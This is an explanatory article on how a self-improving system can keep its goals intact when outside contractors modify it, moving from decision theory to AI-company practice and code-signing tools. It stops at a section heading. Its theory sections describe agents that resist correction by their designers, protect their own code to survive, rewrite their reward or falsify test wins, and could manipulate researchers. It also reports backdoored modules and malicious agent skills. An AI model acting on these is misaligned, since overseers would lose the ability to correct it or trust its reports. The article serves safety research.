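# Keeping a Self-Improving System's Goals Intact When Others Modify It

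## What does it mean for a system to outsource its own modification?

A self-improving system is a program or machine that can change its own software or hardware to do its work better. It can also buy a component, download one or have another program write one, and it then runs partly on work that it did not do and perhaps cannot check. This raises the question of how the system, or the people responsible for it, can tell whether an outside party has changed the system's goals. Researchers in computer security and in the theory of artificial agents have both studied this question, mostly without reference to each other's work.

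### Goals, owners and contractors

Imagine a courier firm with a scheduling system that assigns the next day's parcels to vans every night and picks the routes. Orders have grown and the planning software has become too slow, so the system commissions a faster planning module from an outside supplier.

The *system* is all of the scheduling software, including the part that orders and installs changes. Its *goal* is what its choices should bring about, which is parcels delivered on time without needless driving. We can talk about goals without taking a view about machine minds. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) lets readers treat an AI's goals, fears and beliefs as metaphors, because the argument requires only that the AI act as if it had them.

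Theorists usually write a goal down as a *utility function*, a rule that gives each possible course of events a number, with higher numbers being better. The courier's rule might subtract 20 points for each late parcel and 1 point for each kilometre driven. Suppose the system has two plans for tomorrow. The first has two late parcels and 300 kilometres of driving, so it scores −340. The second has no late parcels and 330 kilometres of driving, so it scores −330, and the system picks it. If the penalty for a late parcel is changed from 20 points to 10, the scores become −320 and −330, and the system picks the first plan instead. The change doesn't cause a crash, and the planner is just as good at finding the highest score as before.

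The courier firm is the *owner*, the body entitled to decide the system's goals. A *contractor* is any outside party or tool that supplies a change, such as a person, a firm, another AI, a service that trains models, or a program that translates code. The *successor* is the version of the system that runs after the change, even if only one module differs. Commissioning a successor still counts as self-modification. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) lists influence over the development of a future AI as one indirect way a system might alter itself.

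*Subversion* is a change to the system's goals, or to how it acts on them, that the owner did not authorise. The edit from 20 to 10 changes the goals. A contractor could also leave both numbers alone but supply wrong travel times for one district, so that the system still maximises the right score but sends the vans to the wrong places. The change need not be malicious, so a typing error that turned the 20 into a 10 would count. If the firm decides that fuel has become too expensive and orders the same edit, the edit is a correction because the firm authorised it.

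A system's agreement to a modification does not rule out subversion either. *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), by Steve Omohundro, the computer scientist whose work began this line of thought, describes a system that had become very poor and might accept payment to change its goals to promote a marketer's products. Unless the owner had approved the sale, the change would be subversion even though the system consented.

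### Omohundro's outside agencies

The idea of a system that hires others to modify it first came up as an objection to banning self-improvement. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies, or "drives", unless designers explicitly counteracted them. Self-improvement is one of these drives, because a better algorithm would help a system pursue almost any goal for the rest of its existence.

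Designers might lock the system out of its own code, or give it something like a revulsion to changing that code. Omohundro thought that neither would work for long, because the system would still benefit from being improved. A capable system would look for another way to get those benefits, and the paper mentions, among other possibilities, that it might "hire outside agencies" to do the work. In a March 2008 talk on the paper, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro made the same point with "proxy agents" that do the computations the system cannot do itself.

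Omohundro also said in the talk that self-modification is delicate, because a change that subtly alters a system's goals can make it behave badly, by its present standards, for its entire future. For example, an agent that loves books might acquire the goal of burning them through a chance mutation or a suggestion from "a malicious arsonist agent". He advised that a system should represent its utility function explicitly and guard it.

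The outside agency example shows how a system could get around a ban on self-modification, and the arsonist example shows why goals should be written down clearly. Together they raise a harder problem, because an agency hired to rewrite part of a system is very well placed to be the arsonist. An explicit utility function helps somewhat, because the owner can compare the successor with a clear statement of the goal. It does not help much if the agency also supplies the software that reads the utility function and acts on it.

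### From ideal agents to AI companies

Three quite different things fit this description, and only one of them is imaginary.

The imaginary one is the ideal utility maximiser of theory. It considers every action *a* open to it and, for each, adds up the utilities of the possible outcomes *o*, weighting each by its probability:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

The agent then takes the action with the highest total. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, imagine such an agent caring only about paperclips. They found Omohundro's arguments intuitively compelling but primarily philosophical, and set out to formalize them mathematically.

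An ideal maximiser treats installing a contractor's module like any other action, using its present utility function to score whatever its successor would go on to do. Suppose a sound planning module would raise the courier's score by 30 points a day and a subverted one would lower it by 600. Installing the module is then worthwhile only if the chance of subversion is below 30/630, or about 4.8 percent. This calculation takes the chance of subversion as given, but a real system has to estimate it, and most of the practical difficulty is in making that estimate.

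Some AI agents already install code written by strangers. People extend the agent OpenClaw with *skills*, stored pieces of code or instructions that it can load, and it has a public marketplace for them called ClawHub. *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub* (Underhill, 2026) reports that in February 2026 researchers at the security firm Koi found 341 malicious skills there, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. Some malicious skills spread a program that steals data from Mac computers, which doesn't change the agent's goals. But Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that nothing separates a skill's code from the agent's authority. Whoever wrote the skill can act through every account the agent has logged into, so the agent's actions may serve somebody else even when its owner's instructions are intact.

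The remaining form is a company that develops AI models and depends on others, now including its current model, to build the next one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that Google put the AI-generated share of its own new code at 75 percent in April 2026, subject to engineers' approval. People have kept a larger share of the other work involved in building a model. Still, Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that by September Anthropic was saying Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development.

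A company whose model writes code for its successor has to check that code, as it would a contractor's. At Anthropic, much of that checking has also gone to Claude, while human review has become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer reads each proposed change before it merges. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes, it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's chat service. Those bugs were ordinary mistakes that nobody had tried to hide, so the figure is a poor guide to how many deliberate changes such a reviewer would catch.

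Anthropic uses the term *recursive self-improvement* for the point at which an AI system could design and develop its successor fully autonomously. It says this has not happened and may never happen. It considers one future in which the rare misbehaviour of today's models compounds as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood. This could happen without any outsider intending harm.

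AI companies also rely on ordinary suppliers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all used one outside firm, Irregular, to test their models' hacking abilities. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from all three companies compromised real computer systems during those tests, and that Irregular attributed the incidents to the same fault in its test environment. Security tools can also give attackers a way in. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* describes how a poisoned security scanner played a part in the breach of LiteLLM, a software package that connects programs to AI models.

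A breach at a supplier can lead, through several steps, to tampering with a tool that the supplier was not hired to provide. In October 2026 Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. One of its clients was Cursor, which makes a code editor and had hired Fireworks to run models. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) relays Cursor's account that a key it had issued to Fireworks opened a store of records from coding agents, that those records contained further credentials, and that these credentials led to a tampered extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in Cursor's marketplace cache.

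### What arrives in a delivery

The courier's contractor sends three things: source code, a binary and a trained model.

*Source code* is the program as people write and read it. A computer's processor cannot run it in that form, so a program called a *compiler* translates it into a *binary*, the machine form that actually runs. Schneider and Smalley's *What is a compiler?* describes this translation as preserving what the program does, but a buyer has no guarantee that their compiler is sound. According to Kaspersky's *Binary code*, anyone who knows the conventions of the programming language can read the source, but only the processor can make sense of the binary. Specialists can partly reconstruct a program from its binary, with effort. But software usually reaches its users in compiled form, as the University of Washington's *Source Code and Object Code* observes, so what a customer runs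 is usually the version that is hard to read.

The trained model estimates how long each journey will take. It is a neural network, and its behaviour depends on its *weights*, numbers set during training, of which there may be millions or billions. Nobody wrote the weights line by line, so they don't have source code as the planning module does. The nearest equivalent is the training data plus the training program, and the contractor has sent neither.

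A *cryptographic hash* is a short, fixed-length string that a public procedure computes from a file. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different string, and if the procedure is sound, nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. If the contractor publishes the hash of its binary and the courier's copy has the same hash, the two copies are identical, but both could still be harmful. For example, they could contain a *backdoor*, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a secret trigger is present. The travel-time model might be accurate on every ordinary order and wrong whenever one particular depot code comes up, and a buyer who did not know the code would have little reason to try it.

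### Four separate claims

Before it installs anything, the scheduling system, or the firm on its behalf, would like to know four things.

1. **Who made the delivery?** The files came from the contractor that the system hired, and nobody altered them on the way.
2. **Did the binary come from the source shown?** A sound compiler, given this source code, would produce this binary.
3. **Does it do what the order asked for?** The module produces plans at least as good as the old ones, and faster.
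4. **Are the system's goals unchanged?** With the module in place, the whole system still pursues what the firm wants and acts on it as before.

These are separate claims, so a buyer who has evidence for one still needs different evidence for the next.

A binary can be compromised even if it comes from the right contractor and the source code is harmless, because an intruder on the contractor's build machine might have added malicious code during compilation. Knowing who sent the files can still reasonably reassure a buyer who trusts the contractor's competence, but that reassurance depends on an extra belief about how well the contractor guards its machines.

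A binary can match its source perfectly and still fail to do the job, because the source itself may be bad. The trained model has no source to match, so the buyer would instead ask whether its weights came from the training the contractor describes. Even if they did, the model's travel times could be inaccurate.

The difference between the third claim and the fourth is the easiest to miss. Suppose the firm runs the new module on a thousand past days and gets excellent plans every time. Those tests cover only the sampled days, so they would miss a backdoor that activates on some other day. They also cover only the module, while the fourth claim concerns the whole system. Even a superb planner could change the 20 to a 10 after the tests if it had permission to write to the system's settings.

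"Unchanged" may also be too strict a standard. *Metagoals Endowing* (2024) distinguishes *goal stability*, in which a system keeps its top-level goals as it changes, from *moderated goal evolution*, in which the goals may shift, but only at a modest pace. It does not expect a full solution for securing either, at least in any general and realistic way. The stricter standard is the natural one for the courier, since the firm ordered a faster planner, not new priorities. If the priorities are to drift at all, the firm must be the one to decide how far.

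A module can also be safe when the firm has no good reason to trust it. A stranger might anonymously post a planning module online that is fast, correct and harmless, but without its source code. It would be right to refuse the module, because the firm could not tell it from a subverted one.

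## When does a system have reason to protect its goals from those who change it?

A system will reject a suspicious module only if it is designed to consider what its successor would do. Omohundro thought that any sufficiently capable system would consider this. He argued that a system will achieve more of its goal if later versions keep pursuing it, so a change of goal is usually a loss by the standard of the present goal. A system that can foresee this loss will avoid it. For example, the paperclip maximiser that Benson-Tilsen and Soares imagine predicts that there would be fewer paperclips if its goal changed, so it has an incentive to keep the goal.

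The argument that a system has reason to protect its goals assumes that the system cares only about maximising its utility function and is intelligent enough to predict that an action will alter that function. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a reply to the philosopher Totschnig, states both assumptions explicitly. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved theorems about why agents gather resources, but none about goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) analysed goals mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, and found that the argument works for one kind of agent but fails for two others that a designer could easily build by mistake.

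### Three agents that can rewrite themselves

At each time step in the model, the agent acts and then receives a *percept*, which is whatever it observes. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's next action for any history of actions and percepts. Each action combines a move in the world with a choice of which policy or utility function the agent will have at the next step. The agent can choose its present one again to avoid a change. It can make any modification at any time, which exaggerates what real systems can do, but a safety result for this agent also covers agents less able to modify themselves.

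Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and the discount factor γ sets how much less later steps count. If γ is 0.9, a utility of 1 at the next step is worth 0.9 now, and the same utility one step later is worth 0.81. A utility of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so no future can be worth more than 10.

The agent ranks its actions with a *value function*, which gives the expected total discounted utility that follows from each action. Everitt and colleagues compare three such functions. Below, *t* is the present step, *k* runs over the present and all later steps, *u* is a utility function and π is a policy.

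- **Hedonistic:** E[ Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ · uₖ₊₁ ], with the present policy π choosing every action. The agent scores each step with the utility function that it will have after that step.
- **Ignorant:** E[ Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ · uₜ ], with the present policy π choosing every action. The agent scores everything with its present utility function, but its forecast ignores the effect of modifications on its own later choices.
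- **Realistic:** E[ Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ · uₜ ], with each action chosen by whichever policy πₖ is installed at that step. The agent scores everything with its present utility function and correctly predicts how a modified version of itself would act.

Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and gets a reward for legal moves and wins. Because of a bug in the interface, the agent can type a certain command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the agent now earns an average of 0.6 a step, so that carrying on is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6, and that after the change it would play carelessly and earn only 0.1 a step by its original utility function.

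The hedonistic agent scores the future with the new function, so it values the change at 10 and carrying on at 6, and it types the command. By Theorem 14, a policy that always installs the constant function is optimal for hedonistic agents in general, because it reaches the maximum of 1/(1 − γ) from any starting point. An agent that has done this no longer has any reason to play chess. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to keep receiving its score, and it could be hard to stop. It might instead not care whether anyone switches it off.

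The ignorant agent scores the future by chess results but expects its present self to keep choosing the moves, so it calculates a value of 6 with or without the change. By Theorem 15, two policies that differ only in the modification they make have the same value for an ignorant agent. The agent doesn't aim to damage itself, but nothing in its calculation stops it from doing so by accident. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover that drives into a rock and breaks its own computer. Agents designed as if they stood outside the world they act on are typically ignorant in this sense.

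The realistic agent also scores the future by chess results, and it foresees that its successor would play badly. Counting from the first step that the successor would control, it values declining the modification at 6 and accepting it at 1, so it declines. By Theorem 16, if the agent's initial policy is optimal by the realistic value function, every policy it later installs will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function.

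The proof is by induction. Suppose the current version chooses optimally by the original function. The agent gives every possible percept some chance of occurring, so installing a successor that would choose worse after even one of them would lower the expected value. An optimal chooser would not do that, so the next version is also optimal, and the same reasoning applies to each version after it.

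The theorem allows harmless changes, such as a rewrite that produces the same behaviour with less computing. It also shows that designers don't have to add a penalty for self-modification to the utility function. An earlier result by Hibbard showed only that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself, which is also true for ignorant agents.

The guarantee covers only the situations that the agent's own choices lead to, and it assumes that the agent knows which of its actions would modify it. It does not stop the agent from tampering with the chess program to make it report false wins. A realistic agent also protects its initial utility function, including any mistakes in it, so it resists correction by its designers. If the designers meant it to learn its goals gradually, it may have reason to modify itself so that it stops learning.

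### Is it irrational to give up a goal?

Theorem 16 assumes that the agent judges the future by its present goal. Omohundro treats this as part of being rational, but some philosophers disagree. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that an agent does not fail to take the means to its ends just by abandoning a goal. In the paper's example, Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it. She gives up the goal on Monday night and declines a slice on Tuesday. She never fails at a goal while she has it, because she had no cake to refuse on Monday and had already dropped the goal by Tuesday.

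A critic in the online discussion of the paper makes a good reply using another of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. The critic says she makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button. At that point she still wants a blue wall, knows she must keep the goal to get one, and passes up that means. The paper answers that while an agent still has a goal, it cannot yet have failed at it by abandoning it. But the critic's objection is that Marian neglects the means, which she can do before she has failed at the goal.

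The critic seems right about anyone who wants the wall to be blue on Wednesday, whatever they want by then. Southan and the other authors mean a goal that matters to the agent only while the agent has it. Another participant expressed the two kinds of goal as sums, in which the agent adds up future outcomes scored either by the values it has today or by the values it will have at the time. An agent using the second sum has a reason to adopt goals that are very easy to satisfy, much as the hedonistic agent does. Southan replied that the paper is not about hedonistic agents and does not predict what an AI will do. It claims only that an agent can change its goals without being instrumentally irrational, and Southan accepted that AIs might keep their goals for other reasons.

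An agent's reason to protect its goals also depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose two actions each produce ten paperclips now, but one of them also replaces the agent's paperclip goal with a cake goal. An agent that considers only the current step rates them equally, but if it looks two steps ahead, it will usually see that changing the goal leads to fewer paperclips later.

Whichever side is right about what "rational" means, a system has reason to guard its goal if its builders made it judge the future by that goal and foresee the effects of changes to it. An owner who has not checked for both can't assume that an intelligent system will guard its goal.

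### When someone else installs the change

Everitt and colleagues consider only changes that the agent makes to itself. In a footnote they set aside the possibility of somebody else changing its utility function and point to a model in which the environment can modify the agent. Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) describes a model of this kind, in which the agent's code and memory are part of the environment, which can rewrite both.

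At each step, the running policy πₜ produces an ordinary action and a *candidate* for the next policy, π′ₜ₊₁. It hands both to the environment. The environment then returns an observation and the *actual* next policy, πₜ₊₁, which may or may not match the candidate. With some notation left out, the value of the running policy is:

V(πₜ) = Σ πₜ(action, π′ₜ₊₁) × Σ ρ(observation, πₜ₊₁ | history, action, π′ₜ₊₁) × [ γₜ · u + V(πₜ₊₁) ]

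The first sum runs over what the agent might send out, and the second over what might come back. Here ρ is the probability of each response, and γₜ is the weight given to utility at step *t*. The last term is the value of the policy that came back, since that policy will run.

Orseau and Ring do not discuss contractors, but their model fits outsourcing well. When the courier firm's system orders a faster planner, the order is the candidate. The contractor, its build machines and the network that carries the files are all parts of the environment, and the delivered module is the policy that comes back. ρ contains everything the system believes about the contractor's honesty and skill. Self-modification as Everitt and colleagues model it is the special case in which the candidate always comes back unaltered. Orseau and Ring note that the terms in the bracket do not use the candidate. For the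 courier firm, this means that a well-written order is valuable only because it makes the contractor more likely to deliver a good module.

The utility function *u* is part of the definition of value and does not have to be stored inside the agent. A contractor could therefore rewrite the whole agent without changing the standard used to score it, roughly as if the owner kept the goal written down somewhere safe.

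An agent in this model can also predict changes it never asked for. For example, Orseau and Ring describe humans updating the agent with new sensors or more efficient code. They contrast this agent with two theoretical designs. AIXI is an idealised learner with unlimited computing power, and the Gödel machine rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. Neither can predict being updated from outside, although the Gödel machine could adopt an outsider's code under a special protocol that includes a proof.

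The model also implies that for any agent that learns from rewards, there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. So no agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments. Applied to outsourcing, this suggests that no design is safe with every conceivable contractor, and that any protection has to rest on assumptions about the contractors that actually exist.

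A year earlier, the same two researchers had studied how an agent would behave if it knew that its surroundings could rewrite it. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) let the environment read and write the agent's code. They also gave the agent a "delusion box", a device that lets it replace its own observations with anything it likes. They compared several agents, including one that seeks rewards, one that seeks knowledge, and a *survival agent*, whose utility is 1 while its code remains in its original form and 0 otherwise.

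The reward-seeking agent behaved just like the survival agent. Its reward arrives as part of its observations, so it can set the box to report a perfect reward forever. It then loses reward only if the environment replaces its code with a program that does not use the box in this way, so protecting its code becomes its whole task.

The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, because it has to stay intelligent to keep learning. But keeping its code intact does not by itself achieve its goal, and the box does not help because made-up observations teach it nothing about the world outside. Ring and Orseau concluded that only this agent, of those they studied, behaved as designed. They present these results as "statements" backed by "arguments", and they argue for the equivalence with the survival agent in a simplified case where the agent's code can take only two forms.

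The reward-seeking agent would be very careful about whom it gave access to its code, but it would do nothing useful. So a system that guards itself closely against contractors may be protecting something other than its owner's goal.

Ring and Orseau also found that a survival agent stops exploring in some environments. For example, an environment might delete the agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent considers this likely enough, it never takes that action again, so it would never learn if the danger had passed. A system that had one bad experience with outside suppliers could likewise avoid them permanently, even if they became safe.

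### How much honesty does a contractor need?

A realistic chess agent might consider hiring a contractor to improve its play. In this illustrative example, carrying on unchanged is still worth 6. An honest contractor would improve its play to 0.8 a step, which is worth 8. A dishonest one would deliver a module that pursues something else and earns 0.1 a step by the chess standard, which is worth 1. If *p* is the probability that the contractor is honest, hiring is worth 8*p* + 1(1 − *p*), which exceeds 6 only when *p* is greater than 5/7, or about 71 percent.

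The other two agents would be bad at choosing a contractor. An ignorant agent expects its current policy to keep choosing its moves no matter what anyone installs, so it values every contractor at 6. A hedonistic agent would hire a contractor who offered to set its utility to 1.

The threshold depends heavily on how well the agent is already doing. If carrying on were worth only 2, hiring would be the better choice whenever *p* was above 1/7, because the agent would have little to lose.

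Whether to hire the contractor also depends on what happens after a bad delivery. If the agent's owner notices the damage after five steps and restores the old version, the dishonest case is worth about 3.95 instead of 1, and the threshold drops from 71 percent to just over 50 percent. A perfect check before installation would be better still. If the contractor charged only for accepted work, the worst outcome would be rejecting the delivery and staying at 6, so hiring would be worthwhile at any *p* above zero. For a contractor at the original 5/7 threshold, the check would raise the expected value from 6 to about 7.4, so the agent should be willing to give up as much as 1.4 for it.

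### Errors that grow and errors that don't

All of this assumes an agent that always picks the best option. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* applies the model of Everitt and colleagues to slightly imperfect agents and finds that the outcome depends on the kind of imperfection.

The damaging kind is imperfect choice. The paper defines an *ε-optimiser* as an agent whose choices fall short of the best available by at most ε in expected discounted utility. After *t* steps in which such an agent can modify itself, the expected loss, measured from that step onward, can be as large as

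min( ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ) )

Because of discounting, a loss that begins at step *t* is multiplied by γᵗ⁻¹ when valued from the first step, so an error valued at ε at the first step can be a much larger loss when it occurs. With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.1, the loss can be as large as 0.1 at step 1, 0.74 at step 20 and 2.1 at step 30. By step 45 it can reach 10, the maximum possible.

By contrast, self-modification does not change the limit on how much value an agent loses through imperfect knowledge. The paper considers agents that choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or a discount factor that is too low. If the utility function is off by at most 0.01 a step, for instance, the loss is at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, at the first step and at the thousandth. Such an agent still chooses perfectly by its own nearly correct standard, so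 it never installs a successor that is worse by that standard.

Another example in the paper depends on the agent's first observation, and a version of it closely resembles a backdoor. In this version, a successor behaves perfectly unless its first observation is a certain signal, which has a 1 percent chance of appearing. If the signal appears, the successor earns nothing from then on and loses 9 points. The expected loss is 0.09, within the tolerance of 0.1, so an ε-optimiser might accept this successor. However, 1 percent may be a bad estimate if somebody else controls the signal.

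These are worst-case results, so an imperfect agent could lose this much but won't necessarily do so. They assume unlimited self-modification and no human operators who could correct the system. An owner who really cares as little about the distant future as the discount factor implies would lose at most ε in today's terms. The growth matters to owners who care about the long run and discount only to make the calculation manageable, which is probably true of most owners of a system meant to run for years.

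### Would a careful AI refuse to improve itself?

By the arithmetic above, an AI should stay as it is if it cannot be reasonably sure that its successor will share its goals. Salib uses this to predict how real AI systems will behave. The usual argument for fearing advanced AI is that a highly capable system can have almost any goal, that it will seek power and resources whatever its goal is, and that giving it the right goal is hard. Salib argues that each of these claims applies just as well to an AI that is considering whether to build a better AI.

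An AI, unlike a person, could copy its objective function, the formula that scored it during training, into its successor, but Salib gives two reasons why this would not be enough to preserve its goals. First, a formula that rewards an AI for the paperclips it makes itself would, once copied, create a rival that wants credit for its own paperclips. The AI could avoid this by having both versions share a single score. Second, training doesn't reliably give a system the goal the formula describes. An AI rewarded for paperclips may have come to value bending metal, while its successor, trained on the same formula, may come to value casting it, and so be a failure by the first AI's standard.

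Experiments provide evidence of this kind of mismatch, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. In one that Salib describes, researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys in an environment that always had more chests than keys. They then moved it to one with twice as many keys as chests. It collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. An AI that wanted to pass on what it had actually learned to value would have to find those values among billions of weights, and nobody knew how to do that when Salib wrote in 2024.

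Whether an AI holds back from improving itself depends on the order in which it becomes able to improve itself, see the risk in doing so, and align the improved version with its goals. Salib works through all six possible orders. An AI that learns to align its successors before it sees any risk would improve itself without pausing. Salib thinks an AI will most likely see the risk first, then become able to improve itself, and solve alignment last, because each ability seems to require most of what the previous one requires. If so, progress should level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". The economist Joshua Gans had earlier reached a similar conclusion with formal models, but he had to assume that an AI could improve itself only by creating narrower systems specialised in gaining power.

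Readers of an early version of the argument objected that many improvements seem to carry little risk to goals, such as faster processors, better search tools or a more accurate picture of the world. Salib accepts that better hardware is relatively safe, but thinks it is a limited kind of improvement and that a large enough gain in speed could itself shift a system's priorities. Another objection was that an AI could run many exact copies of itself. Salib answers that copies with self-centred goals would compete, and that large groups often act in ways none of their members intended. One reader suggested deleting each copy after a short task, which would leave little time for goals to drift apart.

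Another suggestion was to make changes gradually, keep backups and reverse anything that went wrong. This works badly if the modified system decides what to reverse, because a system whose goals have changed has no reason to restore the old ones. It works better if an owner outside the system holds the backups.

It may also be easier for an AI to align its successor than for people to align an AI. Two systems trained in similar ways probably resemble each other more than either resembles a human mind. This objection seems stronger than the others, because Salib's argument depends on the two problems being about equally hard.

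Competition could also weaken an AI's reason to protect its goals. Salib notes that people are likely to stop running old models once they have better ones. An AI that expects this has less to gain from staying as it is, and in the 5/7 calculation the threshold falls quickly when the status quo is worth little. If several AIs compete, those that worry least about keeping their goals may improve fastest. Salib thinks AIs might solve this problem by showing each other their code, and that only a few would need to coordinate at first.

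Events since 2024 neither confirm nor clearly refute the prediction. When Salib wrote, GPT-4 did not seem to be very good at machine learning research. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, so lack of ability no longer keeps AI systems from helping to build their successors. But people at Anthropic make the decision to build a successor, and Salib's argument concerns AIs that make this decision for their own reasons. Salib explicitly excludes tool-like systems that people use to improve AI.

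An AI that wanted a better successor but could not ensure its goals would carry over might look for help. According to one proposal on an AI safety forum, such an AI could cooperate with human researchers, since both sides would want to know how to keep goals stable as abilities grow. The AI would then be relying on people to work out how it could trust those who modify it, and it would have to check their work.

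The proposal's author thought it was probably a terrible idea. It depends on the AI being close to human level, because a much more capable one could manipulate people into doing the research. People would find it hard to verify that the AI really needed their help, and each side would have reasons to break the bargain. The AI's half of the problem might also be easier, so it could learn how to keep its own goals before anyone had learned how to give it the right ones. The joint work would then have removed one of the few constraints on it.

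## What does a digital signature on an update prove?

The chess agent calculation showed how much a system gains from checking an update before installing it. The most common check on software updates is a digital signature. A valid signature is good evidence of where a file came from, but attackers have repeatedly distributed malicious software with valid signatures.

### How code signing works

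The contractor generates two mathematically linked keys, a *private key* that it keeps secret and a *public key* that it gives to its customers. To sign a planning module, it computes the module's hash, applies the private key to the hash, and sends the result, called the signature, with the file. The courier's updater hashes the file it received and uses the public key to check that the signature is valid for that hash. If it isn't, the updater doesn't install the file.

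RSA, an old and still common signature scheme, shows the arithmetic, here with absurdly small numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair (33, 3), the private key is 7 and the module's hash is 4. The contractor raises 4 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder:

4⁷ mod 33 = 16

The signature is 16. The updater raises it to the 3rd power and again keeps the remainder:

16³ mod 33 = 4

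The signature gives 4, which matches the module's hash, so the updater accepts the module. If somebody alters the module in transit and its hash becomes 5, the signature still gives 4, so the updater rejects the module.

An attacker could forge a signature in this example by factoring 33 into 3 × 11 and using the factors to compute the private key. Real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which nobody is publicly known to be able to factor. Real hashes are also much longer, and real schemes pad the hash before signing it.

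A valid signature shows that someone able to use the private key signed exactly these bytes. That person could still be dishonest, and the code could still be bad. The courier also needs another way to confirm that the public key belongs to its contractor, such as finding it printed in the contract.

### Stolen keys and old versions

A thief who copies the private key can sign anything. Someone who controls the courier's network connection can attack without the key, by sending last year's module, which is correctly signed but still has a dangerous fault that the contractor has since fixed.

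The Update Framework, or TUF, is a specification designed to limit both kinds of attack. It divides the signing among four roles with separate keys:

- **Root** lists the keys that clients should trust for the other roles.
- **Targets** lists the hashes and sizes of the files that clients may install.
- **Snapshot** lists the current version of every targets list, so that an attacker can't combine old and new lists.
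- **Timestamp** confirms at short intervals which snapshot is the latest.

A client rejects any list that has expired or is older than one it has already seen. *Tool release metadata v1*, the open-source project Morphir's rules for distributing its tools with TUF, recommends that timestamps last at most 24 hours and root lists at most 366 days. An attacker who kept replaying the last genuine timestamp could therefore hide a new release for about a day. After that, the attacker could still block the update, but the client would detect a problem.

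The timestamp key has to be on a connected machine, where it is easiest to steal, but a thief can do little with it because it can't authorise a new file. The root keys should be kept offline, and a role can require signatures from several keys. Suppose each of three root keys has a 1 percent chance of being stolen in a given year. The chance that a thief can sign is about 3 percent if one key is enough, but about 0.03 percent if two are needed. This assumes that the thefts are independent, which they would not be if all three keys were in the same safe.

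Customers can also switch to new root keys safely, because Morphir's clients accept a new root list only if it is signed with enough of the old keys and enough of the new ones. This protection fails once a thief has enough of the old keys. The TUF specification describes safe recovery from that as nearly impossible, and the publisher then has to send customers a new root through a separate channel.

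The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts widely used open-source infrastructure projects, gave TUF its top maturity rating in December 2019, according to CNCF's *The Update Framework (TUF)*. In late 2026 Morphir was testing against version 1.0.36 of the TUF specification. The big public package collections have been slow to adopt TUF. A plan to use it for PyPI, the main collection of Python packages, had not reached production a decade after it was written, according to EuroPython's *Kairo de Araujo*, the programme entry for a 2024 talk.

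### Public logs and build records

A thief can copy a signing key without the owner noticing. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, reduces this risk by letting developers sign with an identity, such as an email login or the account of an automated build, instead of a key that they must guard for years. It issues a certificate that expires within minutes and records the signature in Rekor, a public log from which nobody can delete an entry unnoticed.

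A developer who watches the log can find out when somebody else signs with their identity. *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes work by the security company Trail of Bits on a tool that sends such alerts, and warns that an entry in the log is not trustworthy by default. An attacker using a stolen identity gets an entry too. The log therefore helps people catch misuse only if somebody is watching it, and only after the misuse has happened.

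Sigstore has released a second version of the log and version 3 of its signing tool, Cosign. Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* lists adopters of its signed build records, including PyPI (November 2024) and Maven Central, a large collection of Java packages (January 2025).

A signature on a finished file doesn't show how the contractor made it. *Provenance* is meant to show this by recording who made a piece of software, from what and by what process. In the in-toto framework, a project's owner signs a plan that lists each step and who may carry it out. Whoever performs a step then signs a record of the hashes of the files that went in and came out. If somebody swaps a file between testing and packaging, the hashes no longer match. CNCF (2025) gave in-toto its top maturity rating in April 2025.

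SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard that grades how much a buyer can rely on such records. At Build Level 2, a hosted build service produces and signs the record. At Level 3, the service must also keep builds from influencing one another and from reaching the signing key. Version 1.2, released in November 2025, includes a "Source Track", which covers how a change entered the source code, including whether it met the project's review requirements (SLSA, 2025). Further parts on build environments and dependencies are still in development.

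### Signing a trained model

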